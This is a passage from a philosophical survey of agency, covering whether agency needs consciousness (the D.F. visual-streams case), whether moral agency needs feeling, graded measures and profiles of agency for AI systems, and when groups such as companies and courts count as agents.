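We shouldn't be too quick to conclude that something has a goal just because attributing one explains its behavior well. The apparent desire of Davidson's heat-seeking missile really belonged to its builders, and Velasquez could likewise say that a company's apparent goals really belong to its members. List has to answer that a company's goals can differ from its members' goals, depending on how the company reaches decisions. But if a company does have its own goals, its lack of experiences doesn't obviously make them less real, since our worry about the missile was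 that its goal belonged to someone else, not that it felt nothing.

Companies are still an imperfect test of whether agency requires consciousness. As Semler points out, someone who thinks it does could say that a company's agency comes from the consciousness of its members.

### The woman who could post a card through a slot she couldn't describe

In 1988 a 34-year-old woman, known in the research literature as D.F., nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Afterward she could still see colors and textures, but she couldn't recognize objects by their shape or tell a square block from a rectangular one.

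David Milner and colleagues tested her with an upright disc containing a slot, which they set at different angles. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, recalls that her reports of the slot's angle had little or no relation to the real angle. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away, she had no difficulty. Her hand began to turn in the right direction as soon as it left its starting position.

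Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, found the same contrast when both tasks used a card. D.F. couldn't turn the card to match the slot while keeping her arm still, yet she posted it accurately. They also gave her blocks that had the same surface area but different widths. A healthy person reaching for a block opens finger and thumb in advance, more for wider blocks, and the gap is widest about three-quarters of the way there. D.F. did the same. But when she used her finger and thumb to show how wide a block looked, the gap was unrelated to the block's width.

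Milner and Goodale explained this by dividing the brain's visual system into two streams. The lower, ventral stream supports conscious perception and recognition, and the upper, dorsal stream guides movement. D.F.'s injury had badly damaged the ventral stream. Another patient, R.V., had damage to the parietal lobes, where the dorsal stream runs, and showed the reverse pattern. She could tell irregular shapes apart but put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up.

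D.F.'s ability had limits. When she had to wait two seconds after a block disappeared before showing how she would grasp it, her grip no longer reflected its width. Healthy people can wait 30 seconds and still match it. When she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped opening, she succeeded about half the time, and when she failed, the object was almost always turned about 90 degrees from the correct angle. She seems to have been able to use the direction of one edge but not to combine the directions of two.

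Other researchers later questioned how normal her movements were. Himmelbach and colleagues compared her early results with those of 20 new volunteers of similar age, and found that she was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card. She was also worse at gripping irregular shapes. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, accept that she has modest deficits in grasping, but point out that her perceptual judgments are far worse. Brain scans have also found damage in her dorsal stream, and Hesse, Ball and Schenk, in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, question whether that stream is intact. She makes large errors when she reaches for things at the edge of her vision.

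Thomas Schenk suggested that D.F. relied on touch. He used a mirror to show her a block where there was nothing to grasp, and her grip stopped matching the block's width. Whitwell and colleagues thought that closing her hand on empty space had turned the task into a pantomime. They repeated the experiment with a real block behind the mirror that always had the same width, so touching it gave her no information about the width of the block she saw. Her grip matched the visible block again. They also asked her to show a block's width and let her pick it up after each attempt, but her estimates didn't improve. These results count strongly against Schenk's explanation, although Milner and Goodale, who proposed the two-stream theory, were among the researchers who obtained them.

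So a person can use the angle of a slot to guide a movement without being able to report or match that angle. But D.F. was awake, could see the disc, understood the instructions and knew that she was posting a card. She was unaware of only one detail of the action. Wu, in *The Case for Zombie Agency*, argues that such evidence does show that unconscious vision guides people's movements, making them "zombie agents", but only to a minimal extent. Mole, in *Embodied Demonstratives*, disputes that even this is a reason to think we have less conscious control than we suppose. A healthy person reaching for a slot may experience it as tilted "that way", where the movement of the hand helps fix which way that is. This experience could be conscious even if the person couldn't put the angle into words.

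The experiments don't refute Searle either. He could say that the process that turned D.F.'s wrist was a mechanism in her brain, not a mental representation of the slot, and that the representation that mattered to her agency was her conscious aim of getting the card through. No experiment on people like D.F. can show whether a being that had never been conscious could have an aim, because all the participants are conscious.

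### Must a moral agent be able to feel?

Formosa and colleagues point out that a conscious agent may not be a moral agent. For example, we don't blame a bear for stealing food from a campsite. They draw on a standard view, which they take from Kenneth Himma, that moral agents can deliberate rationally and recognize moral requirements, and that both abilities require consciousness. But they don't rule out that future machines could have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious.

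In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that moral agents must be able to feel pleasure and pain. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. It may give to charity, or betray a friend and say it is sorry, but it never feels guilt. Véliz argues that the zombie can't understand what it means to hurt someone and can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons or be responsible. Semler replies that a being without phenomenal consciousness could act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons.

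Part of Véliz's case is about real algorithms. Véliz writes that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, and that a program that finds customers for worthless college courses can't wonder whether it is wrong to target poor people. This part is weaker now that language models often change a plan when a user objects to it, and sometimes refuse a task. It also doesn't apply to moral zombies, which by definition respond to objections as people do, so the case against them depends on their inability to feel.

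Gudmunsen argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because we are good at telling who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One could object that we do know other people are conscious, or that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. But apart from companies, we rarely treat non-humans as moral agents, so we have had little practice at telling which of them are, and our judgments are weak evidence.

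Véliz's most promising argument is about understanding. Suppose a man asks a zombie to get off his foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to his reason when it steps back, since it has never felt pain. Semler answers that the zombie could know almost everything about pain, including that people want it to stop and that causing it is wrong, without knowing how it feels. The zombie could also pass the philosopher Alison Hills's tests for understanding why something is wrong, such as explaining the reason in its own words and reaching the right verdict in a similar case.

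People also understand harms they have never suffered. Véliz agrees that someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor, but thinks this requires at least some experience of pain. Semler asks how a little experience could help so much. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we can understand that hurting one is wrong.

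Experience may instead help by showing us that a feeling can be bad for whoever has it, even if it may not tell us what the octopus feels. A zombie could learn this only from what others report. If we asked it why pain is bad, it could mention that people avoid pain and beg for it to stop, but these are signs that pain is bad, not the reason. Most people, though, can't say much more than that pain hurts. Semler grants that the case for understanding in beings without any experience is partly speculative, since there are none to examine.

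A father who gets up at three in the morning to check on a sick child may feel nothing but tiredness, and he still cares about the child. He notices small changes in her breathing, gives up things he wants for her sake and tries again when a remedy fails. A system without feelings could in principle do all of this. Véliz would say that the system's "values" were only items on a list, since "entities that do not feel cannot value", and would add, following David Hume, that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without passions. Semler answers that a being can want others to be well off without wanting a pleasant feeling for itself. That seems right about people, who often do their duty without enjoying it. But the father would be distressed if the child got worse, and some would say that this readiness to feel is part of caring. Someone who defines caring that way makes feeling necessary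 for it, but still has to explain why moral agency requires caring in that sense and not just the reliable concern that the system has.

Many psychopaths are intelligent but feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz concludes that they can't appreciate morality. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents, but bad ones, or that other problems, such as difficulty governing their own behavior, may explain why they aren't moral agents. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they can't show what a being without any feelings would lack.

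Blame includes several practices, and only some depend on whether the blamed agent has feelings. Judging that someone knowingly did wrong without an excuse doesn't depend on how they feel. Semler imagines a zombie that harms someone, then explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason not to hold it responsible. But Véliz points out that punishing a robot by locking it in a cell would be a mere show, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. Reproaching a zombie to make it feel guilty would be equally pointless. Semler accepts that some of these practices would be inappropriate, and that theories that base responsibility on emotions, such as P. F. Strawson's, will still exclude a being that has none.

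Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That would be a bad result, but it doesn't follow from calling a machine responsible. When a manager orders an accountant to falsify the books and the accountant does it, we can blame them both.

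## Does agency come in degrees?

A definition that requires life, language or consciousness sorts everything into agents and non-agents. Some people who study AI think this is the wrong way to describe the systems they work with. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where four speakers rejected the idea that agency is all or nothing. One of them, Dominic Martin, defended something close to the functional definition and took its low threshold as a further reason to treat agency as a matter of degree. But a low threshold doesn't imply degrees. A museum that lets in anyone over the age of three admits a five-year-old just as fully as a ten-year-old.

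People who say that agency comes in degrees may mean any of four things:

- one system has a capacity to a greater extent than another
- one system has more of the relevant capacities than another
- some systems are borderline cases, so that the question whether they are agents has no definite answer
- we are more confident that one system is an agent than that another is

Each of these can be true without the others. Two chess programs may have the same capacities, although one looks four moves ahead and the other twelve. If engineers give Pettit's bottle-righting robot a program for learning from its mistakes, the robot gains a capacity, but it sees and grips bottles no better until it makes a mistake.

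A property can come in degrees without having borderline cases. A 20-degree angle is more acute than an 80-degree angle, but the cutoff for acute angles is exactly 90 degrees. The reverse is also possible. Some small piles of sand are borderline heaps, yet a pile of a million grains isn't more of a heap than a pile of half a million. In *"Free Will" is Vague*, Amaya argues that free will comes in degrees, and then argues separately that no sharp boundary divides free actions from unfree ones.

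Our confidence that a system is an agent is different from the degree to which it is one. Suppose a closed crate contains either Pettit's robot or a machine that just swings its arm, chosen by a coin toss. Under the functional definition, we should be 50% confident that the crate contains an agent, but neither machine is half an agent. Opening the crate would settle which machine it contains, whereas in a borderline case we could know everything about how a system works and still have no definite answer about whether it is an agent.

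### Equal above a threshold

The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "range property" for a property that everything within a certain range has equally. For example, all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, although some are closer to the center than others. Rawls used the idea to explain how people could be entitled to equal justice even though their moral abilities differ. Anyone who has these abilities to a certain minimum degree is entitled to equal justice, and having more of them doesn't increase the entitlement.

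Being an agent might also be a range property. A chess grandmaster plans better than a beginner, but it would be strange to call the grandmaster's moves more fully actions. On this view, the capacities behind agency vary while agency itself does not. Ferreira, by contrast, allows agents above the five-element minimum to have more or less agency. Ferreira and a follower of Rawls could agree about both players' capacities and still disagree about whether one has more agency.

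The disagreement over whether agency comes in degrees is mostly about words, but each usage suits a different purpose. A court deciding whether someone acted needs a yes or no, while an engineer deciding how closely to supervise a machine may need to know how much agency it has.

### Profiles in place of yes or no

The engineer would also want to know in what respects one machine is more of an agent than another. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, therefore describes agents along five dimensions:

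- goal-directedness, which is aiming for certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances
- autonomy, which is starting one's own activity and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge
- efficacy, which is affecting the world without someone else's help
- planning, which is pursuing things now because they will be useful later
- intentionality, which is acting for reasons that one can reflect on

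Dung thinks that everything alive has at least a little of the first three. Planning and intentionality take more intelligence. Scrub jays can plan, but perhaps only humans and a few other animals have intentionality in this sense. A language model without software tools has neither autonomy nor efficacy, since it runs only when prompted and produces only text.

For Dung, every agent must be goal-directed, while the other four dimensions only add to what an agent can do. A robot that chose its movements at random might start moving by itself and knock things over, but Dung would not count it as an agent because it would not be pursuing a goal.

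The lowest degree of agency requires only a goal, and a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program meets this standard, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. A higher degree of agency requires a system to track what its actions lead to separately from how valuable those results are, as the rats with the devalued food seem to have done.

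Efficacy is the most doubtful of the five. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes, have diminished agency because they depend on others to affect the world. They can achieve less. But a woman with the syndrome who decides to sell her house, and gives the instructions by blinking, does both as fully as anyone else could.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so that regulators can fit their rules to particular kinds of system. The autonomy scale is adapted from one for self-driving cars and runs from complete dependence on a person to needing no oversight. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and where it acts. Acting in a simulation counts least, acting through people who take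 the system's advice counts more, and acting directly on the physical world counts most. Goal complexity rises from one simple goal, to many subgoals that the system must balance, to goals that it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks that the system can handle.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
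| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are now old, but the grades still show differences that a simple "yes" would leave out. AlphaGo chooses its own moves in the board game Go but can affect only the game. A Waymo car can cause irreversible physical changes, but it only drives.

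A system's profile can change while the model inside it stays the same. Giving a chatbot a web browser, for example, raises its efficacy. This makes the profile useful to a regulator, who needs to know what the system can do in its present circumstances. The profile is less useful to someone who wants to know what sort of thing the system is, since a person doesn't become less of an agent by going to prison.

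### Which system is more of an agent?

Profiles don't always tell us which of two systems has more agency overall. Suppose we score systems from 0 to 1 for autonomy and planning. System A scores 0.9 for autonomy and 0.2 for planning, while system B scores 0.4 and 0.7. The ranking depends on the weights:

| Weight of autonomy to planning | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 |
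| 1 to 1 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8 |

The two systems are the same in every row. Unless something favors one set of weights, there is no fact about which system has more agency overall. A purpose can favor a set of weights. A regulator who wants to prevent accidents has reason to weight efficacy heavily, while a philosopher interested in reasons would give more weight to intentionality.

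Under a rule Dung offers, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule doesn't require weighting the dimensions, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If we apply it to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades, Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs are unranked. For example, the car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

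We could add up the grades, which would put the car ahead 14 to 13, but if generality counted double, the two would tie. We would also have to assume that all the steps are the same size, and it is hard to see what would make a step from 2 to 3 in generality equal to a step from 3 to 4 in autonomy.

The ranking can also depend on whether the systems are in use or idle. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) grades six AI systems on seven dimensions, once for what they do in use and once for what they do when idle. Apple's assistant Siri has a higher average than ChatGPT in use (1.71 to 1.57 out of 5), but ChatGPT has the higher average when idle (0.86 to 0.29) because of features such as overnight research. These grades are weak evidence, because Presgraves assigned all of them and also built the highest-scoring system. Siri's lead comes from a single point on one dimension. Even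 with perfect grades, we would still have to decide how much idle activity should count.

We can still say that an adult human has more agency than a bacterium. The adult presumably scores higher on every dimension, so the choice of weights doesn't matter.

### A probability of being an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, get a single number without weighing capacities against each other. They start from Dennett's idea that we can predict a system either from how it works or from its beliefs and goals, and compare two sets of models. Device models specify how the system responds to each input. Agent models specify a goal and assume that the system usually does what serves that goal best. Each set gives the observed behavior some probability, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, turns these into a probability that the system is an agent.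 If we start out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, the formula is:

P(agent given the behavior) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the behavior under the agent models, and D is its probability under the device models. If G is 0.08 and D is 0.02, the result is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four colored balloons. The result was almost 0 when they made the triangle go in circles or turn whenever it met a wall. It was almost 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. A hundred random moves gave 0.08.

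A result of 0.8 behaves like a measure of how good our evidence is that the system is an agent, rather than how much agency it has. If we watch the system for twice as long and its new behavior also favors the agent models by four to one, the odds become 16 to 1 and the result rises to 0.94, but watching something for longer doesn't make it more of an agent. The result also depends on what we thought beforehand. If we had started with a 10% probability that the system was an agent, the same behavior would have given 0.31 instead of 0.8.

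The result also depends on the choice of models. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The result was almost 1 when the agent models allowed for a change of goal, but agent models with a fixed goal explained the path less well than the device models did.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective. They think we can describe any physical system as an agent or as a device, and that the probability measures how much sense it makes for an observer to use one description instead of the other. If so, the probability is neither evidence of a hidden fact about agency nor an amount of agency.

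A thermostat's result should stay near 0.5 however long we watch it, because "turn on the heating when the room is below 20 degrees" and "keep the room close to 20 degrees" are about equally simple and predict much the same behavior. A different system might get 0.5 only because we had seen very little of it. The same number can therefore describe both a system that looks like a borderline case and one that is merely unfamiliar.

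### Adaptive circuits and a maze

This method judges a system only by its behavior. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that behavior can mislead, since the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They instead sort systems into three classes by how they process information. A Class I system has no memory and only reacts to each input. A Class II system has an internal state, so past inputs also affect its response, but it combines past and present inputs by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes in response to what the system has done. They propose that being a Class III system is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

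The simulations tested one device of each class. The Class I device was a thermostatic switch. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received in the past. The Class III device was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity to suit its recent activity. Each device received an input that rose and fell regularly, and its output was plotted against that input. The switch showed no trace of earlier inputs. The ordinary memristor's plot formed a loop, which showed that it had a memory, and the loop stayed the same from cycle to cycle. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually drifted because its sensitivity was changing.

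The simulations show that the three classes leave different traces, but not that an agent must belong to Class III. People who accept the functional definition will deny that it must, since Pettit's robot meets that definition even if it follows the same rules forever. The simulated thermostat is also a poor guide to real ones, because it changed state on a fixed timetable regardless of its input.

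The boundary between the top two classes depends on how we describe a device. The adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to a rule that never changes. If we count the sensitivity as part of the device's internal state rather than its rule, the memristor becomes a Class II system. Barandiaran and colleagues faced a similar problem because a modeler using their equations had to decide what was a state and what was a condition.

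Active inference is a theory from neurobiology that says agents choose actions they expect to reduce their uncertainty and bring about what they prefer to observe. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose empowerment as a graded measure of agency. Empowerment is the amount of control that an agent's choice of action gives it over what it observes next. In their example, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions whose expected results differ.

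In the example, a simulated agent is in a T-shaped maze where one arm, chosen at random, contains cheese and the other gives a shock. The agent can't leave an arm once it enters, but it can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, going left and going right have the same expected result, an even chance of cheese or a shock. The agent therefore has only two distinct options, guessing an arm or visiting the cue, and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it guesses, nothing it does afterwards makes a difference, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If it visits the cue, its three actions all have different expected results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

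Wilson and colleagues describe these results as intermediate, low and high agency, but the agent is the same in all three positions. When it is stuck in one arm of the maze, it has lost its options, like the burglar in prison, but it still has its capacity to act.

Wilson and colleagues note two further complications. A standard software version of the maze also records the agent's position, so every action leads to a different observation and empowerment is maximal from the start. And if we count only the actions consistent with the agent's preferences, an agent that reliably wants cheese has an empowerment of 0, because it will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese. By that measure, a person with firm preferences would be less of an agent than someone who didn't care what happened, which seems backward.

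At the symposium that Facal describes, Clémence Bergerot observed that empowerment shifts attention from goals to control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment to measure how much control an AI agent has over its environment, and it seems better suited to this narrower task.

### Is there a sharp lower boundary?

Someone who accepts that agents differ in their capacities might still think that a sharp line separates having some agency from having none. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, holds that whenever we interact with, explain or appraise something, we first need to determine whether we are dealing with a doing or a mere happening. That suggests a sharp line if the question always has a yes-or-no answer, but a distinction can be basic and still have borderline cases. Ferrero mentions that behavior under a compulsion is hard to classify because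 it shares only some features with clear cases of action.

People can draw a sharp line for practical purposes even if there is none in nature. A court, for example, has to decide whether a defendant acted, because it can't partly convict someone of murder. Similarly, a country can set its voting age at 18 without supposing that anyone's judgment suddenly improves at that age.

Profiles also suggest a line between a score of zero and any higher score, but that line is only as sharp as the test for scoring above zero. In Dung's account, a system is minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it is useful, and usefulness comes in degrees. Saying that a seedling "wants" light may save a gardener a little thought, and there is no obvious point at which the saving becomes too small to count.

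A better approach is to look for a test that gives a definite answer. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) announces a formal definition of agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. The thermostat would keep turning it on in cold weather, so it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, are therefore an agent under this definition.

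This gives a definite answer once we have decided what belongs to the system. But adaptation also varies. One system might adjust to a reversed heater but not to a weak one, and another might adjust only after a thousand cold nights. We would still have to decide how much adaptation is enough.

The strongest reason to expect a sharp line is that gradual changes can have sudden effects. Water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature. A protocell lasts only if it repairs its membrane as fast as the membrane decays, so a slight difference in repair rate can determine whether it survives. If agency requires a self-maintaining network, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, a tiny difference in one capacity could separate an agent from a non-agent.

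A system could also improve a great deal without getting any closer to being an agent. At the symposium, Barandiaran suggested that current AI may be intelligence without agency. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said that language models are not agents in any meaningful sense because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and she doubted that greater intelligence would automatically make them agents. People who accept the functional definition will disagree with her about beliefs and desires, but they can agree that intelligence and agency are different.

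Child development makes a sharp line harder to accept. A newborn's arms jerk about, and some months later the same child reaches for a toy. If the line is sharp, there was a moment when she acted for the first time. A defender of the line can reply that we just don't know when that moment was. This is plausible for the protocell, because we can say what changes when repair falls behind decay. It is less plausible for the child, who gains control of her hand over hundreds of clumsy attempts, each a little better aimed than most of those before it.

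## When does a collective count as one agent?

A child reaching for a toy has the eyes, memory and hand she needs in one body, whereas the capacities a company needs are often spread over many people. The sales staff know what customers want, the board sets the goals, and the factory workers make the product. None of them could do all this alone, so if the company is an agent, it is one because of their combined capacities.

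A system can be an agent even if its capacities are spread across different parts. Suppose engineers connect a program that makes plans for any goal it receives, a memory that records where things are, and a robot arm that follows instructions. They also store a standing goal to keep a table clear. The planner can't move anything, the memory can't plan, and the arm does nothing until it receives instructions. But the connected system meets the functional definition, and it still would if its parts were in different cities and communicated by radio. So non-agents can make up an agent, as long as each part can use what the others supply. Anyone who thinks people are agents should expect this, since people consist of molecules.

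Companies are a harder case because their members are already agents. In an old fable, a blind man carries a lame man, who tells him where to walk. Neither could make the journey alone, but their cooperation explains everything that happens, so there seems to be no need to count the pair as a third agent. Someone who thinks a company is an agent has to show how it differs from people helping each other.

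### French's decision structures

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies have intentions of their own because they have a "corporate internal decision structure". This includes an organization chart, which shows who holds which position and who reports to whom, and rules for recognizing a decision as the company's, which cover procedures and basic policies. In French's example, three executives vote on whether an oil company should join a uranium cartel. A vote to join counts as the company's decision if they follow the procedures and the decision fits the company's policies, but a private agreement among the same three people over dinner would not count.

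French used Davidson's idea that one event can have several descriptions. When an executive raises her hand, she is voting, and under the company's rules her vote is also part of the company's decision. Her reason can differ from the company's. If the vote is on joining a cartel, she might vote yes to please her boss, while the company's reason for joining is to protect its profits.

French's account explains how we can tell a company's decisions from its employees' private ones. But the rules it relies on might only settle what we call the company's decision. A chess club could adopt a rule that the result of a coin toss counts as the club's decision, but this wouldn't give the club a mind of its own. List and Pettit argue for the stronger claim that a group has to form its own judgments to be consistent.

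### Three judges and a contract

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
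| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers conflict with the law. The defendant wins by 2 to 1 if the court has the judges vote on liability alone, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and liability is decided from those results.

A group's decision can even contradict the view of every member. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, although each condition has a majority of 2 to 1. If they decide by voting on each condition,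 the group accepts a sacrifice that all three oppose.

The problem can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party also opposes borrowing, consistency may require the cuts, but a majority may still vote against them. The party then has to overrule that majority or abandon a position it announced earlier.

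### Why no similar procedure works

List and Pettit proved that other voting procedures with certain features of majority voting have the same problem. Suppose a group has to judge two separate claims, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". The group's judgments should be:

- complete, so that it accepts either each claim or its denial
- consistent, so that it never accepts both a claim and its denial
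- deductively closed, so that it accepts any claim on the list that follows from what it already accepts

List and Pettit also set three conditions for the procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

- Universal domain: the procedure works whatever the members think, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which members hold which judgments.
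- Systematicity: the procedure treats all claims alike, so that if the same members accept two claims, the group accepts both or neither.

The theorem states that no procedure can satisfy all of these requirements in a group of two or more.

The case of the three judges shows why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that claims with equal support get the same treatment, so the court must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it has rejected the denial of "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", and the court has rejected P. Larger odd-numbered groups can divide in a similar way. In an even-numbered group, half the members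 might accept "P and Q" while the other half deny it. The claim and its denial then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

Groups can avoid the problem only by giving something up. They can give up anonymity by letting one person decide, or systematicity by voting only on the premises. But the members may disagree about which claims are the premises, because someone who is sure the defendant isn't liable may take this as a reason to doubt there was a breach.

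Another option is to give up universal domain and rely on the members' opinions being similar enough. Suppose we can line up an odd number of members so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent.

A group can also give up completeness and accept only claims that a very large majority supports. If there are k claims, not counting denials separately, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For three claims, this means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members reject each claim the group accepts, so at least one member must accept all of the group's judgments. Since that member is consistent, the group is too. But the group will often have no view on a claim, and may be unable to act.

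So a group that adopts the majority view on every question can't be sure of remaining consistent. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with declared purposes will face this problem and has to solve it by reasoning as a group. He calls such groups "social integrates" and thinks they have intentions of their own.

### Do only the members act?

An individualist can accept the theorem and still deny that any group is an agent. The three employees chose the procedure, cast the votes and bought the guard. They ended up with something none of them wanted, but so can two people who agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, and those two people and the coin don't make up a third agent.

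The theorem does not refute this position. It implies that a group's judgment about a claim can't always depend in the same way on what the members think about that claim. But the members' judgments about the premises can still determine everything the group thinks. For example, a clerk could work out the court's verdict from the ballots. A group can also avoid inconsistency by adopting all of one person's judgments, and then it seems natural to call that person the agent.

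List and Pettit have a better reply if we look at how a group behaves over time. A coin toss settles one question and has no bearing on the next. The party in September has to remember what it decided in January and June, notice a conflict and choose what to revise. If it regularly does this, and changes its plans when it learns they aren't working, it has lasting goals and a lasting picture of its situation. It may keep these goals even after everyone who first voted for them has left. Under the functional definition, this is enough to make the party an agent. People who agree with Velasquez that intentions require a conscious mind will not be persuaded.

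Individualists also can't settle the question by pointing out that groups depend on their members. *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* (de Haan, 2022) assumes that a group's abilities can't change unless some of its members' abilities change. Even then, many different combinations of employees could give a company the ability to take over a rival. People's abilities depend on their cells in much the same way, and people are still agents. The individualist can answer that employees know what they are doing and cells don't. This difference shows that the employees are agents, but the individualist still has to explain why the company can't be one too.

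Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents begin. According to Pettit, individuals form a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively. But undertaking something is an action, so it seems the group must already be an agent to become one. The obvious answer is that the founders do the undertaking. Each of them signs the papers as an individual, and the company starts to act only when its procedures are in use. This works for companies, but it is less clear how to explain groups that nobody founded.

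### Flocks and ant colonies

Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency come from the enactive approach, which explains the mind starting from how living things maintain themselves. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) applies these conditions to groups. It defines a collective agent as an agent whose parts are also agents, so the robot arm with its planner and memory wouldn't count as a collective agent.

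Stapleton and Froese begin with flocks of birds. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated realistic flocks by giving each bird three rules: avoid collisions, match its neighbors' velocity and stay close to them. A flock seems to move itself, and it may even count as an individual. But Stapleton and Froese don't see how it could have norms of its own. A flock exists only while the birds follow the rules, and it never faces a threat that it could escape by changing what it does. Starlings may be a counterexample, because they bunch together when a falcon attacks. But if each starling is just trying to keep other birds between itself and the falcon, the bunching doesn't serve any goal of the flock's.

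Colonies of ants, bees and termites are better candidates. Their members are so specialized that they can't survive alone, and chemical markers distinguish members from outsiders. When the colony is short of food or its temperature changes, the insects respond in ways that help it survive. Some die defending it. But an ant colony can move to a new site only if each ant walks there. Stapleton and Froese therefore wonder whether a colony is unified enough to be an agent, and place it between a flock and an animal's body. It isn't obvious why lacking a single body should count against the colony, since a robot whose parts communicate by radio lacks one too.

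Despite their doubts, Froese and Stapleton suggest that a country may qualify as an agent, since it has its own norms and its own dealings with other countries. A company also seems to sustain itself to some extent. Its sales pay the wages of the people who make the sales, and its managers cut costs when money runs short. But it goes bankrupt partly because of rules people have made. In this it resembles the AI agent whose operator deletes it when it can't pay for its computing. Froese and Stapleton don't want societies to become more like organisms, because this would greatly reduce people's freedom.

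### Mobs and the Update Argument

A mob has no board and takes no votes, so it isn't an agent by French's standard. The functional definition also seems to exclude most mobs. If some rioters find the front door locked and try the windows, they usually do so because each of them wants to get in, not because the mob has a plan.

Some philosophers require less organization. Margaret Gilbert holds that people form a collective agent when they openly commit to doing something together "as a body", even something as simple as going for a walk. Raimo Tuomela thinks people can act as a group if they are committed to its central goals and values, which he calls its ethos. On either view, a riot mob or a loose political movement might be an agent.

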